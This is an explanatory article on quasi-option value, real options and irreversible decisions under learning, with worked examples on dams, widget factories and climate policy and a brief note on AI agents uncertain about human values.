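# Irreversibility and Quasi-Option Value in Decisions Made Under Learning

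## Choosing between acting now and keeping a choice open

Quasi-option value is the benefit of delaying an irreversible action when relevant information may arrive before the next chance to choose. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in environmental economics in 1974, after economists had argued for several years over how a government should decide whether to dam a river or clear a forest. A closely related idea in investment theory concerns how firms decide when to build a factory. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have applied quasi-option value to software agents that act on people's behalf.

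In the simplest version of the problem, a decision-maker can act today, which leaves nothing to choose tomorrow, or wait and still be able to take the same action then, usually at some loss from the delay. That loss is fairly easy to see. The benefit of waiting is harder to value, and most of the theory is about how to value it correctly, including in the cases where it is zero.

### What makes an action irreversible

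An irreversible action removes later choices that cannot be restored, or can be restored only at a prohibitive cost. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, judge irreversibility by an action's consequences, since every action might seem irreversible in the literal sense that the past can't be changed. A manufacturer who makes too many goods this month can make fewer next month and lose little. One who builds too large a factory has sunk money into equipment that is hard to sell or use for other work, and the mistake lasts for years.

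Their clearest example is the geysers of Yellowstone National Park. A government that reserves the geysers for visitors can later repeal the law and use the hot water to generate electricity. But generating electricity first will in time lower the underground pressure until the geysers stop, and no later law will restart them. The clause about prohibitive cost covers less clear cases. For instance, engineers can remove a dam, but the sediment that settled behind it stays, and a different landscape develops on top of it.

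These choices are also asymmetric, which matters as much as their permanence. Developing a natural area permanently rules out preserving it. Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, observed that leaving the area as it is keeps every future option open. The only cost of waiting is the income that development would have earned in the meantime.

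### Uncertainty, signals and learning

A permanent choice is difficult because nobody knows exactly what the alternatives will be worth later. If we knew what a forest would be worth in thirty years, we could simply compare the figures. Fisher and Krutilla described a wild grass, related to corn, that botanists had found in a remote mountain area of Mexico shortly before the area's planned development. The grass is a perennial, while farmers must replant ordinary corn every year. A successful cross between the two might save American farmers roughly $4 billion a year, a figure that Fisher and Krutilla called highly conjectural.

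Most disputed land holds no undiscovered species useful for medicine or crop breeding. But as Fisher (1987) pointed out in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, knowledge of what land holds tends to improve as biologists find new species, screen them for medicines and try them in crop breeding. Someone deciding about the same forest in ten years will probably know more than someone deciding today.

In this literature, learning means receiving information, before a later choice, that changes the decider's probabilities. The information comes as a signal, an observation that is correlated with the unknown fact but may be imperfect. Suppose a decider thinks a valley has a 25 percent chance of holding something valuable, and orders a survey. The survey gives a positive result for 80 percent of valuable valleys, but also for 20 percent of worthless ones. Out of 100 such valleys, 25 are valuable, of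 which 20 test positive, and 75 are worthless, of which 15 test positive. After a positive result, the updated probability that the valley is valuable is therefore 20 in 35, or about 57 percent. After a negative result, it is 5 in 65, or about 8 percent.

If a survey were equally likely to come back positive for both kinds of valley, its result would leave the decider's probability at 25 percent. Even a good survey can't be expected in advance to raise or lower that probability on average. The positive result has a 35 percent chance and the negative one a 65 percent chance, and the average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by those chances, is exactly 25 percent. So the prospect of learning is no reason to think better of the valley now. Any reason it gives to wait must come from what the decider could do with the result.

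### The valley over two periods

The expected value of an uncertain payoff is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a one-in-four chance of 20, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 5. An expected-value maximizer picks the action with the highest expected value.

In a numerical version of the valley example, an authority decides in the first of two periods whether to develop the valley or preserve it. Development in the first period yields 6 in each period and cannot be reversed. Preservation yields 3 in the first period, perhaps from visitors, and lets the authority choose again in the second. Developing the valley then yields 6, while leaving it wild yields 20 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. The units could be millions of dollars or any other measure of value. To keep the arithmetic simple, payoffs in the two periods count equally.

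| Plan | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop at once | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Preserve, then develop | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Preserve in both periods | 3 | 20 with probability 0.25, otherwise 0 | 8 |

Suppose first that the authority will learn nothing between the two periods. Such problems are solved backward, starting with the last period. If the authority has waited, it still believes in the second period that the valley has a one-in-four chance of being valuable. Leaving the valley wild is then worth 5 on average and developing it is worth 6, so the authority develops. Waiting is therefore worth 3 in the first period plus 6 in the second, or 9 in total, while developing at once is worth 12. The authority should develop at once, because waiting would give it 3 less in the first period and lead to the same development in the second.

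V<sub>N</sub> is the value of a first choice when later choices cannot use new information, and V<sub>L</sub> is its value when they can. In the valley, V<sub>N</sub>(develop) is 12 and V<sub>N</sub>(wait) is 9.

Now suppose that the authority will learn whether the valley is valuable before it makes its second choice. The value of developing at once is still 12, because development leaves no later choice for the information to improve. The value of waiting is no longer 9, because that figure assumed the authority would make its second choice without this information. That choice was close, at 6 against 5, and the two options would have tied if the probability had been 0.3 instead of 0.25. With the information, the authority can develop a worthless valley for 6 and keep a valuable one for 20, so the second period is worth 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 20, or 9.5 on average. Adding the 3 from the first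 period makes V<sub>L</sub>(wait) 12.5. The quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, V<sub>L</sub>(wait) minus V<sub>N</sub>(wait), or 3.5. Waiting is better than developing at once because this amount is more than 3, the difference between 12 and 9.

Fisher used a model with the same structure and contrasted it with what he described as common practice in applied work, which is to replace uncertain future benefits with their averages and then compare totals. The table uses this calculation, which gives the right answer if no new information will arrive, but otherwise leaves out the authority's ability to respond to what it learns.

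Both Fisher's version of the model and the valley example also assume that the facts become known by the second period whatever the authority does in the first. Fisher thought this reasonable for wild habitats, because people learn what a forest contains by studying it rather than clearing it. He granted that in other settings a little development might itself provide information, and he considered this an empirical question.

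### Where the question came from

Economists came to this problem by evaluating American dams. In 1958 John Krutilla, of the research institute Resources for the Future, published a book with Otto Eckstein that compared rival plans for Hells Canyon on the Snake River. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf 2016) recounts that they carefully weighed electricity, flood control and navigation but treated the wild canyon's appeal as outside economic efficiency, a choice Krutilla later regretted.

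In "Conservation Reconsidered", published in the *American Economic Review* in 1967, Krutilla argued that some people value the mere existence of a wild place, such as a canyon, so its loss is a real cost of development, just as concrete is. He added that preserving a landscape leaves a society free to develop it later, but development cannot be undone. He also borrowed a suggestion from the economist Burton Weisbrod that people who put no value on a place today might do so in future, and that this possibility is worth something now. Banzhaf treats this as the starting point for the later work on irreversibility.

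Krutilla also worried about the cumulative effect of many decisions. In a short magazine article, Krutilla (1967) described what happens when a public agency settles each land dispute in favor of the majority's taste. Each decision may look fair on its own, but it uses up one of the remaining places that suit a minority, such as whitewater canoeists, until none is left.

Also in 1967, the Supreme Court voted six to two to send a license for another Hells Canyon dam back to the Federal Power Commission. The majority thought the commission had hardly explored several matters, including whether delaying construction might serve the public better than building immediately. Krutilla appeared before the commission as an expert two years later.

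Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) published the analysis behind that testimony as *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*. By a conventional calculation, the dam was worth about $2.9 million a year, while the quantifiable benefits of preserving the canyon, nearly all from fishing and hunting, were about $895,000 in the first year. But better power stations elsewhere would steadily reduce the dam's advantage, while demand for wilderness was rising and nobody could create more of it. With both trends included, preservation needed a first-year benefit of only about $80,000 to match the dam over the long run. The value per visitor-day was an informed guess, since nobody had systematically studied demand for the canyon. Still, the estimated benefit was about eleven times the required benefit, and changing any one of the main assumptions by a quarter changed the required benefit by at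 most half.

This was a strong argument for leaving the canyon alone, but learning played no part in it, because the calculation took the forecast trends as given. The underlying theory was that a planner should build less than today's benefits would justify if the planner would soon want to undo some of that development. Fisher and colleagues did remark that a decision not to build could be revised later, for instance if energy costs stopped falling, but they did not estimate the value of being able to revise it.

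Two 1974 papers, one by Arrow and Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, added a missing element by letting information arrive between the first decision and the second. The idea has included this condition ever since. Under OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, for example, uncertainty and irreversibility can change the decision rule in this way only where there is also an opportunity to learn more.

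### Two questions

Irreversibility does not always give a reason to wait beyond an action's expected value on present information. The action was irreversible in both versions of the valley example, but this gave no such reason in the version without learning. Hells Canyon had a case for restraint that did not depend on learning. People who say that a decision deserves extra caution because it is permanent may have either kind of argument in mind, or neither, and the two require different evidence.

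The other question, on which opinions differ, is whether the reason to keep a choice open, where it exists, would restrain an AI agent that is unsure what people want. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that standard expected-value optimization commits too early because it treats a decision as a one-off calculation and gives too little weight to quasi-option value. This fairly describes an agent that works from the table above, but it is less clearly true of expected-value maximizers in general. An agent that reasons backwards from the second period, knowing that it will have learned something by then, counts the benefit of waiting as part of the expected value. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives some support to this more hopeful view. It studies agents that are uncertain about their own values and proves that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine those values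 has strictly positive expected utility.

An AI agent in the authority's place would be uncertain about what people value, which a botanist's survey can't settle. The case for waiting would depend on whether the agent expects to learn more about those values before its next choice, whether anything it might learn would change what it does, and how much would be lost by delaying.

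## Real options and the value of waiting to invest

In the valley example, the authority should wait because what it expects to learn is worth slightly more than the income it loses by waiting. Firms face a similar choice when they consider building a factory or drilling a well. They can't recover most of the money once they spend it, but they can often wait until they know more about the market.

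Economists call a firm's opportunity to invest now or later a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up its option, so it gives up the chance to decide later as well as the money. Under the traditional rule in corporate finance, a firm should invest whenever a project's net present value is positive, meaning that the expected income, discounted to today, exceeds the cost. This rule leaves out the value of the option the firm gives up.

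### A factory that can wait a year

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) illustrates the problem using the example of a factory that makes one widget a year forever. The factory costs $1,600, has no running costs and has no resale value. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there permanently. The interest rate is 10 percent, so a dollar received next year is worth about 91 cents today.

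If the firm builds now, it sells one widget immediately for $200 and expects an average of $200 a year from then on. At 10 percent interest, that later income is worth $2,000 today, so the factory is worth $2,200. Its net present value is $600, so the firm should build under the traditional rule.

If the firm waits and the price rises, the factory will be worth $3,300 next year, for a profit of $1,700. If the price falls, the factory will be worth $1,100 and the firm won't build it. A 50% chance of making $1,700 a year from now is worth $773 today, while building now is worth $600. The difference, $173, is the value of waiting. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

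### Delay and learning

The $173 combines the effect of delay with the effect of learning. To separate them, suppose the firm had to commit today to building next year, whatever the price turned out to be. It would expect to make $600 next year, worth $545 today, or $55 less than building now. It would lose the $200 from this year's widget but save $145 by paying for the factory a year later. The $55 loss is the pure postponement value, the gain or loss from committing now to act later with nothing learned in between.

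The remaining $227 is the quasi-option value. In the earlier notation, V<sub>L</sub>(wait) is 773 and V<sub>N</sub>(wait) is 545 (both rounded). The gain comes entirely from the case where the price falls. The committed firm then has to spend $1,600 on a factory worth $1,100, while the informed firm avoids this $500 loss. A one-in-two chance of avoiding that loss next year is worth $227 today.

This split settles a disagreement among environmental economists. Fisher (2000) argued in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was equivalent to the one Arrow and Fisher introduced in 1974. Mensink and Requate (2005) replied that the two differ by the pure postponement value. In the factory example, Dixit and Pindyck's option value is $173 and Arrow and Fisher's is $227. Traeger (2014) then explained in *On Option Values in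 Environmental and Resource Economics* how both relate to an ordinary net present value calculation.

The firm should wait if the first figure is positive or, equivalently, if the second exceeds what it would lose by delaying. For example, if this year's widget sold for $450 and next year's possible prices were unchanged, the quasi-option value would still be $227. But the firm would lose $305 by delaying, so it should build at once.

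The pure postponement value can also be positive, which makes waiting worthwhile even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose everyone knows that widgets sell for $100 this year and will sell for $200 from next year on. Building now earns $500. Building next year earns $600, which is worth $545 today, so waiting gains $45 and the quasi-option value is zero. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive a general rule that it is best to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and to act when the two rates are equal. They apply it to fields from evolutionary biology to economics. In the widget example, the reward grows by 20 percent in the first year, faster than the 10 percent interest rate, and then stops growing.

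*Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) notes that Conrad, writing in 1980, treated quasi-option value as equivalent to the expected value of information. The two are equal if the firm has already decided not to build this year, but not if it is free to build now. If that firm expected no information, it would build now and make $600. Learning the price raises the value of its best plan to $773, so the information is worth $173 to it rather than $227.

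### How valuable a project must be

Most firms can invest at any time, and news about their markets arrives continually. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel studied this version of the problem in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986). In their model, a project's value changes at random from moment to moment, by amounts proportional to its current size. The best policy is to invest as soon as the value reaches a certain threshold. When the cost is fixed, the threshold is

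X* = I × β / (β − 1)

where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( ((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ² )

The symbols have the following meanings:

- X is the current value of the completed project, and X* is the value at which the firm should invest.
- I is the cost of investing, which the firm can't recover.
- r is the yearly interest rate.
- δ is the payout rate, the yearly income from a completed project as a share of its value. A firm that waits goes without this income.
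- σ is the volatility, the typical size of the random changes in the project's value over a year, as a proportion of that value.
- β is a number greater than 1 that depends on the other rates. It falls as volatility rises, which raises the threshold.

The traditional rule sets the threshold equal to the cost. With interest and payout rates of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, β is 2, so the threshold is twice the cost.

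Below the threshold, the opportunity to invest is worth (X* − I) × (X/X*)<sup>β</sup>. The first factor is the profit from investing at the threshold, and the second discounts that profit for the time the project may take to get there, if it ever does. Consider a project that costs 100 and is currently worth 120, with the same rates as before. Investing now would gain 20. Waiting until the project reaches the threshold of 200 would gain 100, so the opportunity is worth 100 × 0.6², or 36, which is 16 more than the gain from investing now.

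The table gives the threshold as a multiple of the cost, with an interest rate of 4 percent.

| Volatility | Payout rate of 4 percent | Payout rate of 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 percent | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 percent | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 40 percent | 3.7 | 6.7 |

The first row again shows the effect of pure postponement. With a payout rate of 2 percent, delaying a year loses 2 percent of the project's value but saves 4 percent of its cost. Delay is therefore worthwhile until the project is worth twice its cost, even if its future is certain. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) makes the same separation for forced delays to product launches by comparing the loss to a company that holds an option to launch with the loss to one whose launch is committed and only postponed.

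One way to isolate the effect of uncertainty is to subtract the threshold without uncertainty from the threshold with it. *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants* (2026) does this for the carbon price at which an owner should permanently close a plant. It holds the expected carbon price constant, varies the uncertainty around it, and measures the option value as the resulting increase in the threshold. By this method, uncertainty accounts for 1.4 of the 3.4 in the table's last column at 20 percent volatility, so attributing the entire gap between the threshold and the cost to learning would overstate the effect of learning.

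The formula gives a high threshold without assuming any dislike of risk beyond what market prices already reflect. Risk aversion can actually shorten the wait. *Getting real with real options* studies investors who can't fully offset a project's risk by trading other assets. Their threshold is lower than the standard one but still above the project's cost, and it falls to that cost as risk aversion becomes extreme. Waiting for a better opportunity is itself a gamble, so a very risk-averse investor places little value on it.

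### Volatility as a rate of learning

In this model, the firm always knows the project's current value, and the volatility σ measures how far that value is likely to move before the firm next considers it. Each movement is news, so higher volatility means that more news will arrive in a given time. The table therefore does not show that firms should wait longer whenever they are more uncertain.

Uncertainty that never resolves gives no such reason to wait, as in the valley without learning. Suppose widgets might be slowly poisoning their users and nobody will find out for fifty years. The firm should include this risk in the factory's expected value, which may then be too low to justify building. But if the factory is still worth building, the risk gives no reason to put it off until next year.

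The timing of information matters even when all of it eventually arrives. *Kalman filter approach to real options with active learning* models an investor who learns most near the beginning. The investor is usually too uncertain to act at first, but waiting longer becomes less valuable as there is less left to learn. Most simulated investors who act do so fairly early.

Volatility can even slow learning if it obscures what the firm is trying to learn. In *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (2025), a firm can observe its profits but does not know their underlying growth rate. Its best decision depends on its current profit and its belief about growth. If profits fluctuate more, a good year is weaker evidence of fast growth. *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (2025) measures the speed of this learning by a signal-to-noise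 ratio. The standard formula would be misleading here because it treats every fluctuation as useful information.

*Invest or Exit?* (2019) notes that greater uncertainty favors a longer wait when the investment is irreversible, the uncertainty resolves gradually, and the firm can postpone. It also describes an exception, in which a firm with declining profits can either close or pay once to boost its profits and still close later. If the boost is large enough, higher volatility makes the firm invest sooner. Investing keeps the firm in business long enough to benefit from a possible recovery, and the option to close limits its losses if none comes.

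### Why only bad news matters

Ben Bernanke showed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) that the decision to wait depends on how bad the possible bad news is. How good the good news might be doesn't affect the decision, because a firm that has already built its factory benefits from a price increase just as much as one that builds afterward.

In the widget factory example, if the high price were $500 instead of $300, building now would be worth $1,600 and waiting would be worth $1,773. Both figures are $1,000 higher than before, so the value of waiting is still $173. With the high price back at $300 and the low price at $50 instead of $100, building now would be worth only $350, while waiting would still be worth $773, because a firm that waits never builds at the low price. The value of waiting would rise to $423.

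The bad news must also be bad enough to change the decision. If the low price were $150, next year's factory would be worth $1,650 even after the price fell, and the firm would build it anyway. The quasi-option value would then be zero, and waiting would lose $55.

Boyarchenko and Levendorskiĭ, in *Universal bad news principle and pricing of options on dividend-paying assets*, extend Bernanke's result to continuous decisions, including cases where values can jump. Their rule replaces the income at each future date with the lowest level reached by that date. The firm should invest once this more pessimistic stream is worth enough, on average, to cover the cost. Later recoveries don't raise this stream, so only new record lows change it.

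The value of waiting goes to whoever holds the option, and the delay may hurt others. In the example, a firm that waits has only a 50 percent chance of ever building, so a town that wants the factory would prefer the firm to build now. *Providing Certainty* (2026) models a party in the town's position. This party gains the same amount no matter when the investment happens, but it still pays to reduce the investor's uncertainty because an investor who waits may never invest. In the widget case, the town could promise the firm $380 next year if it builds now and the price then falls. The promise costs $173 in expected present value, exactly enough to make the firm indifferent between building now and waiting.

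### Rivals

The factory example assumes that the opportunity will still exist next year. If a competitor might take it first, the firm has to multiply the $773 from waiting by the probability that the opportunity survives. The firm should build now if the chance of losing the opportunity is more than about 22 percent. *Playing with ghosts in a Dynkin game* (2019) considers a harder version, in which each firm must estimate the probability that it has a competitor at all.

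The danger is greatest when being first is worth much more than being second. Each firm then has a reason to invest slightly before the other, and the other has a reason to move earlier still. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) finds that mutual preemption between two firms destroys value, although firms can avoid it under some conditions.

Competition can also reduce the value of waiting without a race to invest first. Steven Grenadier's *Option Exercise Games* (2002) models firms that add capacity gradually and sell in the same market. A monopolist delays expanding because each new unit lowers the price of everything it already sells, but a firm with many rivals bears only a small part of that loss. If a 1 percent rise in price reduces demand by 1.5 percent, a monopolist expands only when the price is three times the level at which new capacity breaks even. With two firms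 the multiple is 1.5, and with ten it is about 1.07.

In Grenadier's model, firms commit to plans that don't respond to what their rivals actually build. Back and Paulsen (2009) objected that this is not credible, since a real firm would respond. In *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024), Steg allows two firms to react to each other's capacity. If both build whenever the price exceeds a fixed level, then in the only equilibrium every investment just breaks even and the value of waiting disappears. But some of that value can survive if the price at which the firms build also depends on how much capacity each one has. Overexpansion is then unprofitable because it causes the rival to build at lower prices in future.

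Firms may delay investment even when they earn nothing from waiting. The break-even price in Steg's model includes the same factor, β/(β − 1), as McDonald and Siegel's threshold. New capacity from rivals holds prices down in good times, but nothing holds them up in bad times, so a new plant can break even only if the price is already fairly high when the firm builds it. Delay alone is therefore not evidence that firms' options are valuable.

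*Volatile hiring* shows that waiting has no option value in the standard economic model of hiring. New employers can enter freely in that model, so nobody holds a scarce opportunity worth saving for later.

Rivals can also delay a firm's irreversible decision to leave a market. Yuya Takahashi (2015) studied American movie theaters in the 1950s, when television was taking their audiences. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) report in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* that Takahashi estimated theaters closed an average of 2.7 years later than would have been best for the industry as a whole. Less than 4 percent of this delay came from owners strategically waiting for their rivals to close, and the rest came from ordinary competition.

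### How people and firms time their investments

Ryan Oprea, Daniel Friedman and Steven Anderson tested the theory in the laboratory in *Learning to Wait* (2009). Participants watched the value of an investment opportunity move at random and chose when to pay a fixed cost to take it. The opportunity could also expire without warning. The experimenters varied the movements and the risk of expiry so that the best value at which to invest was close to the cost for some participants and far above it for others. Participants in the first group invested at close to the best value, on average. Those in the second group invested too early at first, but moved toward the best value over many rounds.

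Acting early isn't always a mistake, since people may find waiting unpleasant. *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* reports a simpler experiment in which participants saw a series of numbers and chose when to accept one. When the researchers added a forced delay before each new number, 21 participants accepted lower numbers than the theoretical optimum. A model that included a personal penalty for waiting fit their choices better than the alternatives. This is only indirect evidence about investment, but it suggests that an experimenter's optimum can leave out drawbacks that matter to participants.

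Field evidence is harder to obtain because researchers rarely know what firms expect. Ryan Kellogg (2014) found an unusually suitable case in Texas oil drilling. A well is a single, irreversible investment, and its size depends mostly on geology, so the main decision is when to drill. Oil options are also actively traded, so researchers can use their prices to estimate how much traders expect the oil price to move.

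Kellogg found that companies drilled less when expected volatility rose, by about as much as a model of optimal drilling predicted. As Aguirregabiria and colleagues point out, drilling followed expected volatility more closely than it followed past changes in the oil price. This supports the theory specifically, because the value of waiting depends on information that has yet to arrive. General nervousness after a turbulent year could also reduce drilling, but drilling would then probably follow past volatility more closely.

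Nicholas Bloom (2009) estimated a model in which companies lose money when they resell equipment or interrupt production to install it. When uncertainty rises, companies neither buy nor sell equipment under a wider range of conditions. Capital then moves more slowly to the most productive companies, which lowers productivity in the economy as a whole, even though waiting may be sensible for each company.

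However, uncertainty does not always reduce investment. Jihye Jeon (2020) studied container shipping companies, which order ships without knowing how demand usually behaves. Jeon estimated that they learn from experience but give a ten-year-old observation only 45 percent of the weight of a current one. In a simulation where companies knew the long-run pattern of demand, they invested 17 percent less in total, and the combined profits of these companies and other producers rose by 85 percent. Their investment also responded less to demand, mostly in boom years. Real companies seem to have read too much into each boom and ordered too many ships, even though they would have learned more about whether the boom would last by waiting.

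## Degrees of irreversibility, and cases where waiting is irreversible too

In the valley example, the authority can never undo development, but few real decisions are so absolute. People can often pay to restore what they have changed, and some effects fade without help. Waiting can also close off choices, because a problem may become impossible to fix while the decider is still studying it. Either fact can overturn the advice to wait.

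### Impossible, expensive or slow to fade

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that reversibility is a continuum. Even a lost forest can grow back, so he asks how much it would cost to reverse an effect. Effects that are literally impossible to reverse are at the far end of the scale.

In the valley example, suppose the authority could return a developed valley to its wild state before the second period. It would do this only if the valley proved valuable and the 20 from a wild valley, less the cost of restoration, exceeded the 6 from leaving the development in place. The cost is therefore prohibitive if it is more than 14, because the authority will then never choose restoration and development is irreversible for practical purposes.

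If restoration costs 8, the authority would restore the valley if it turned out to be valuable, and developing at once would be worth 13.5 on average. Waiting is still worth 12.5, so the authority should develop at once. The quasi-option value of waiting remains 3.5, but learning also adds 1.5 to the value of developing, because the authority can use the news whether it waits or develops. The two plans are worth the same when restoration costs 12. If restoration costs between 12 and 14, the authority should wait, even though it could undo the development and would do so if the valley turned out to be valuable.

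Other effects fade slowly. Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, cite an estimate that 13 to 18 percent of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the atmosphere for several thousand years, while the rest disappears over centuries. A government can stop emitting at any time, but it can't easily remove what it has already emitted. How much this matters depends on the rate of decay. If 2 percent of the remaining pollutant disappeared each year, half would be gone in about 35 years.

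A decision can also become irreversible in practice even when it could physically be undone. In a 1989 case about a federal project in an undeveloped area, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, considered whether to halt work that an agency had approved without a proper environmental study. Sunstein explains that Breyer's concern was partly psychological, since officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than to abandon one they have just begun. An accurate study may therefore have no effect on the decision if it is finished too late.

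### Lost flexibility and lost uniqueness

According to Sunstein, "irreversible" can have two meanings. In economics, an action is irreversible if it gives up choices that new information might make valuable. In environmental ethics, a loss is irreversible if nothing can substitute for what is lost. When a species of tiger dies out, for example, people lose something unique that they did not value in the way they value money.

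The difference is clearest when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose biologists knew everything about a species, including that it would never yield a medicine or a useful crop. Letting it die out would then sacrifice no quasi-option value, but the world would still lose something irreplaceable. Sunstein thinks that flexibility better explains concern about climate change, while uniqueness better explains concern about extinction.

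Something can have no substitute and still have finite value. Sunstein points out that people will give up only so much to protect an endangered species or keep up a friendship. The claim is that money measures such losses badly, which leaves open how much anyone should give up to prevent them. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he adds that a loss can be irreparable even when some repair is possible, if the repair is not enough. The valley calculation could allow for this by giving a restored valley a lower value than an untouched one. It would still express the difference as a number, and people who hold the second view doubt that a number can capture it.

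### Whether every act is irreversible

A simple objection to the concept of irreversibility is that every act is irreversible because time moves in one direction. Sunstein's example is a person named Jones who plays tennis instead of working and can never get the afternoon back. Delay is irreversible in the same sense. If a government postpones drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, the oil it would have produced in those years will not be available then.

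The losses in the objection are real, but most of them don't remove later choices. After the tennis, Jones can still work or play tomorrow, and nothing Jones learns overnight would be more useful if Jones had worked that afternoon instead. The quasi-option value of working is therefore zero. The delayed oil is a real loss, like the 3 that the valley authority gives up in the first period by waiting, and the calculation already includes it in the pure postponement value.

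An irreversible action gives a reason to wait only if it removes a choice the decider might later want, and if the decider may learn in time whether they want it. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein notes, but few people would ever want the tooth back, so permanence alone gives little reason to delay removing it.

Sometimes, though, time does remove such a choice. Sunstein mentions couples who would pay a great deal to keep open the possibility of another child, even if they are unsure they want one. Age will eventually end that possibility, so waiting until they are sure can rule out another child as permanently as deciding against one.

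### Irreversible losses on both sides

American courts faced the same problem in environmental cases. Some appeals courts used to presume that a project should stop if the agency behind it had broken environmental law. They made an exception when stopping the project would itself irreparably harm the environment. For instance, a ban on using a logging road might prevent the removal of diseased trees and let an infection spread through a national forest.

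In climate policy, the judge Richard Posner argued that modest cuts in emissions now would give us the option to slow warming at lower cost later. Sunstein replied that cutting emissions can be irreversible too, because governments and firms can't recover the money they spend on it, and a move from coal to nuclear power may bring permanent risks of its own. He still concluded that the likely losses from warming justified greater investment in cuts.

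Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls the two kinds of irreversibility sunk costs and sunk benefits. A power station that installs expensive filters can't recover the money if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. But a ton of gas kept out of the air now is a lasting benefit that a later policy can't fully replace, which is a reason to act. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, find that when environmental uncertainty is small, the tension between the two leaves no simple rule. *The curious role of "learning" in climate policy* likewise finds that the ability to learn later can justify either stricter or looser near-term policy.

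### Kolstad's two papers

The economist Charles Kolstad modeled this conflict in 1992. As Pindyck describes it, the model has three periods and a pollutant that never decays, and people learn more about the pollutant's harm between the first and second periods. If cutting emissions involves no sunk cost, faster learning means that people should emit less at first. If the cost is partly sunk, faster learning could mean that they should emit either more or less at first.

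The risk of permanent damage is a reason to emit less today, while the risk of wasted investment is a reason to invest less in pollution control. Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) develops the theory of these two opposing reasons and separates both from risk aversion. Its companion, Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), compares the sizes of the two effects in a numerical model of economic growth and climate.

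The results depend on what counts as irreversible. Narain and Fisher (2000) report in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital* that Kolstad treated emissions as irreversible if they can't be negative, meaning nobody can take gas back out of the air, and equipment as sunk if it wears out slowly.

Suppose a country will learn in ten years whether it can safely emit a total of 60 units of gas or 100. If it emits 40 in the first decade, it can still stay within either limit by emitting 20 or 60 more. The gas is permanent, but the country hasn't lost any option it would have used. If it emits 70 in the first decade and then learns that the limit is 60, it will want to remove 10 units but won't be able to. Being unable to remove gas gives the country a reason to emit less at the start only in this second case.

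The condition for equipment is similar but depends on good news instead of bad. Suppose control equipment loses half its capacity over the decade, and the country will want a capacity of 10 if the gas proves fairly harmless and 50 if it proves dangerous. If the country builds 30 now, it will have 15 left, which is 5 more than it wants if the gas proves fairly harmless. If it builds 20 or less, it will never have too much. Durability matters under this definition because equipment that wore out completely within the decade could never be left over.

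In Kolstad's numerical model, the accumulation of greenhouse gases had no significant effect of this kind, while sunk control equipment had a small one. That is plausible if the country in the example is far from the limit on negative emissions, since a few years of emissions would not make it want to remove gas from the air. But Narain and Fisher note that the limit does matter to people who inherit a large stock of gas and want to reduce it quickly. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air would weaken the limit by making past emissions possible, though expensive, to reverse.

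Kolstad found that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it might leave more flexibility. A government unsure about climate damage can therefore act early without committing to a permanent policy.

Narain and Fisher found nearly the opposite about the relative importance of gas and equipment. In their model, people divide a fixed income between consumption and pollution control while facing a constant risk of catastrophe. They call equipment sunk if its owners can't convert it back into consumption, and pollution irreversible if it hardly decays and no equipment can remove it. Making equipment harder to convert had no effect on long-run investment, but slower decay increased it. The same held, under certain conditions, when pollution raised the risk of catastrophe. If slower decay raised that risk steeply enough, people might instead consume more now, because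 they could not count on having a future.

However, as Narain and Fisher acknowledge, nobody in this model can act on new information. Slower decay increases investment because each ton does harm for longer, which people would take into account even if they expected to learn nothing. This reason for restraint, like the case for preserving Hells Canyon, doesn't depend on quasi-option value. The lack of learning also helps explain why sunk costs had no effect, since nobody discovers that the equipment was unnecessary. The two sets of results therefore concern different questions and don't contradict each other.

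### Estimates of how much it matters

In Pindyck's numerical example, an economy emits 300,000 tons of a made-up pollutant a year, and 2 percent of the accumulated stock disappears annually. Each ton in the air does $20 of harm a year, and this figure changes at random with a volatility of 20 percent. Ending emissions would cost $2 billion, all of it sunk. The interest rate is 4 percent.

In Pindyck's model, ending emissions now would prevent harm worth $2.5 billion, for a net gain of $0.5 billion. But the option to end them later is worth $0.78 billion, so the government should wait until the yearly harm reaches $32 a ton. If the harm were certain to stay constant, the government should act at anything above $16. Uncertainty therefore doubles the threshold, as it does in McDonald and Siegel's investment model with a volatility of 20 percent and interest and payout rates of 4 percent.

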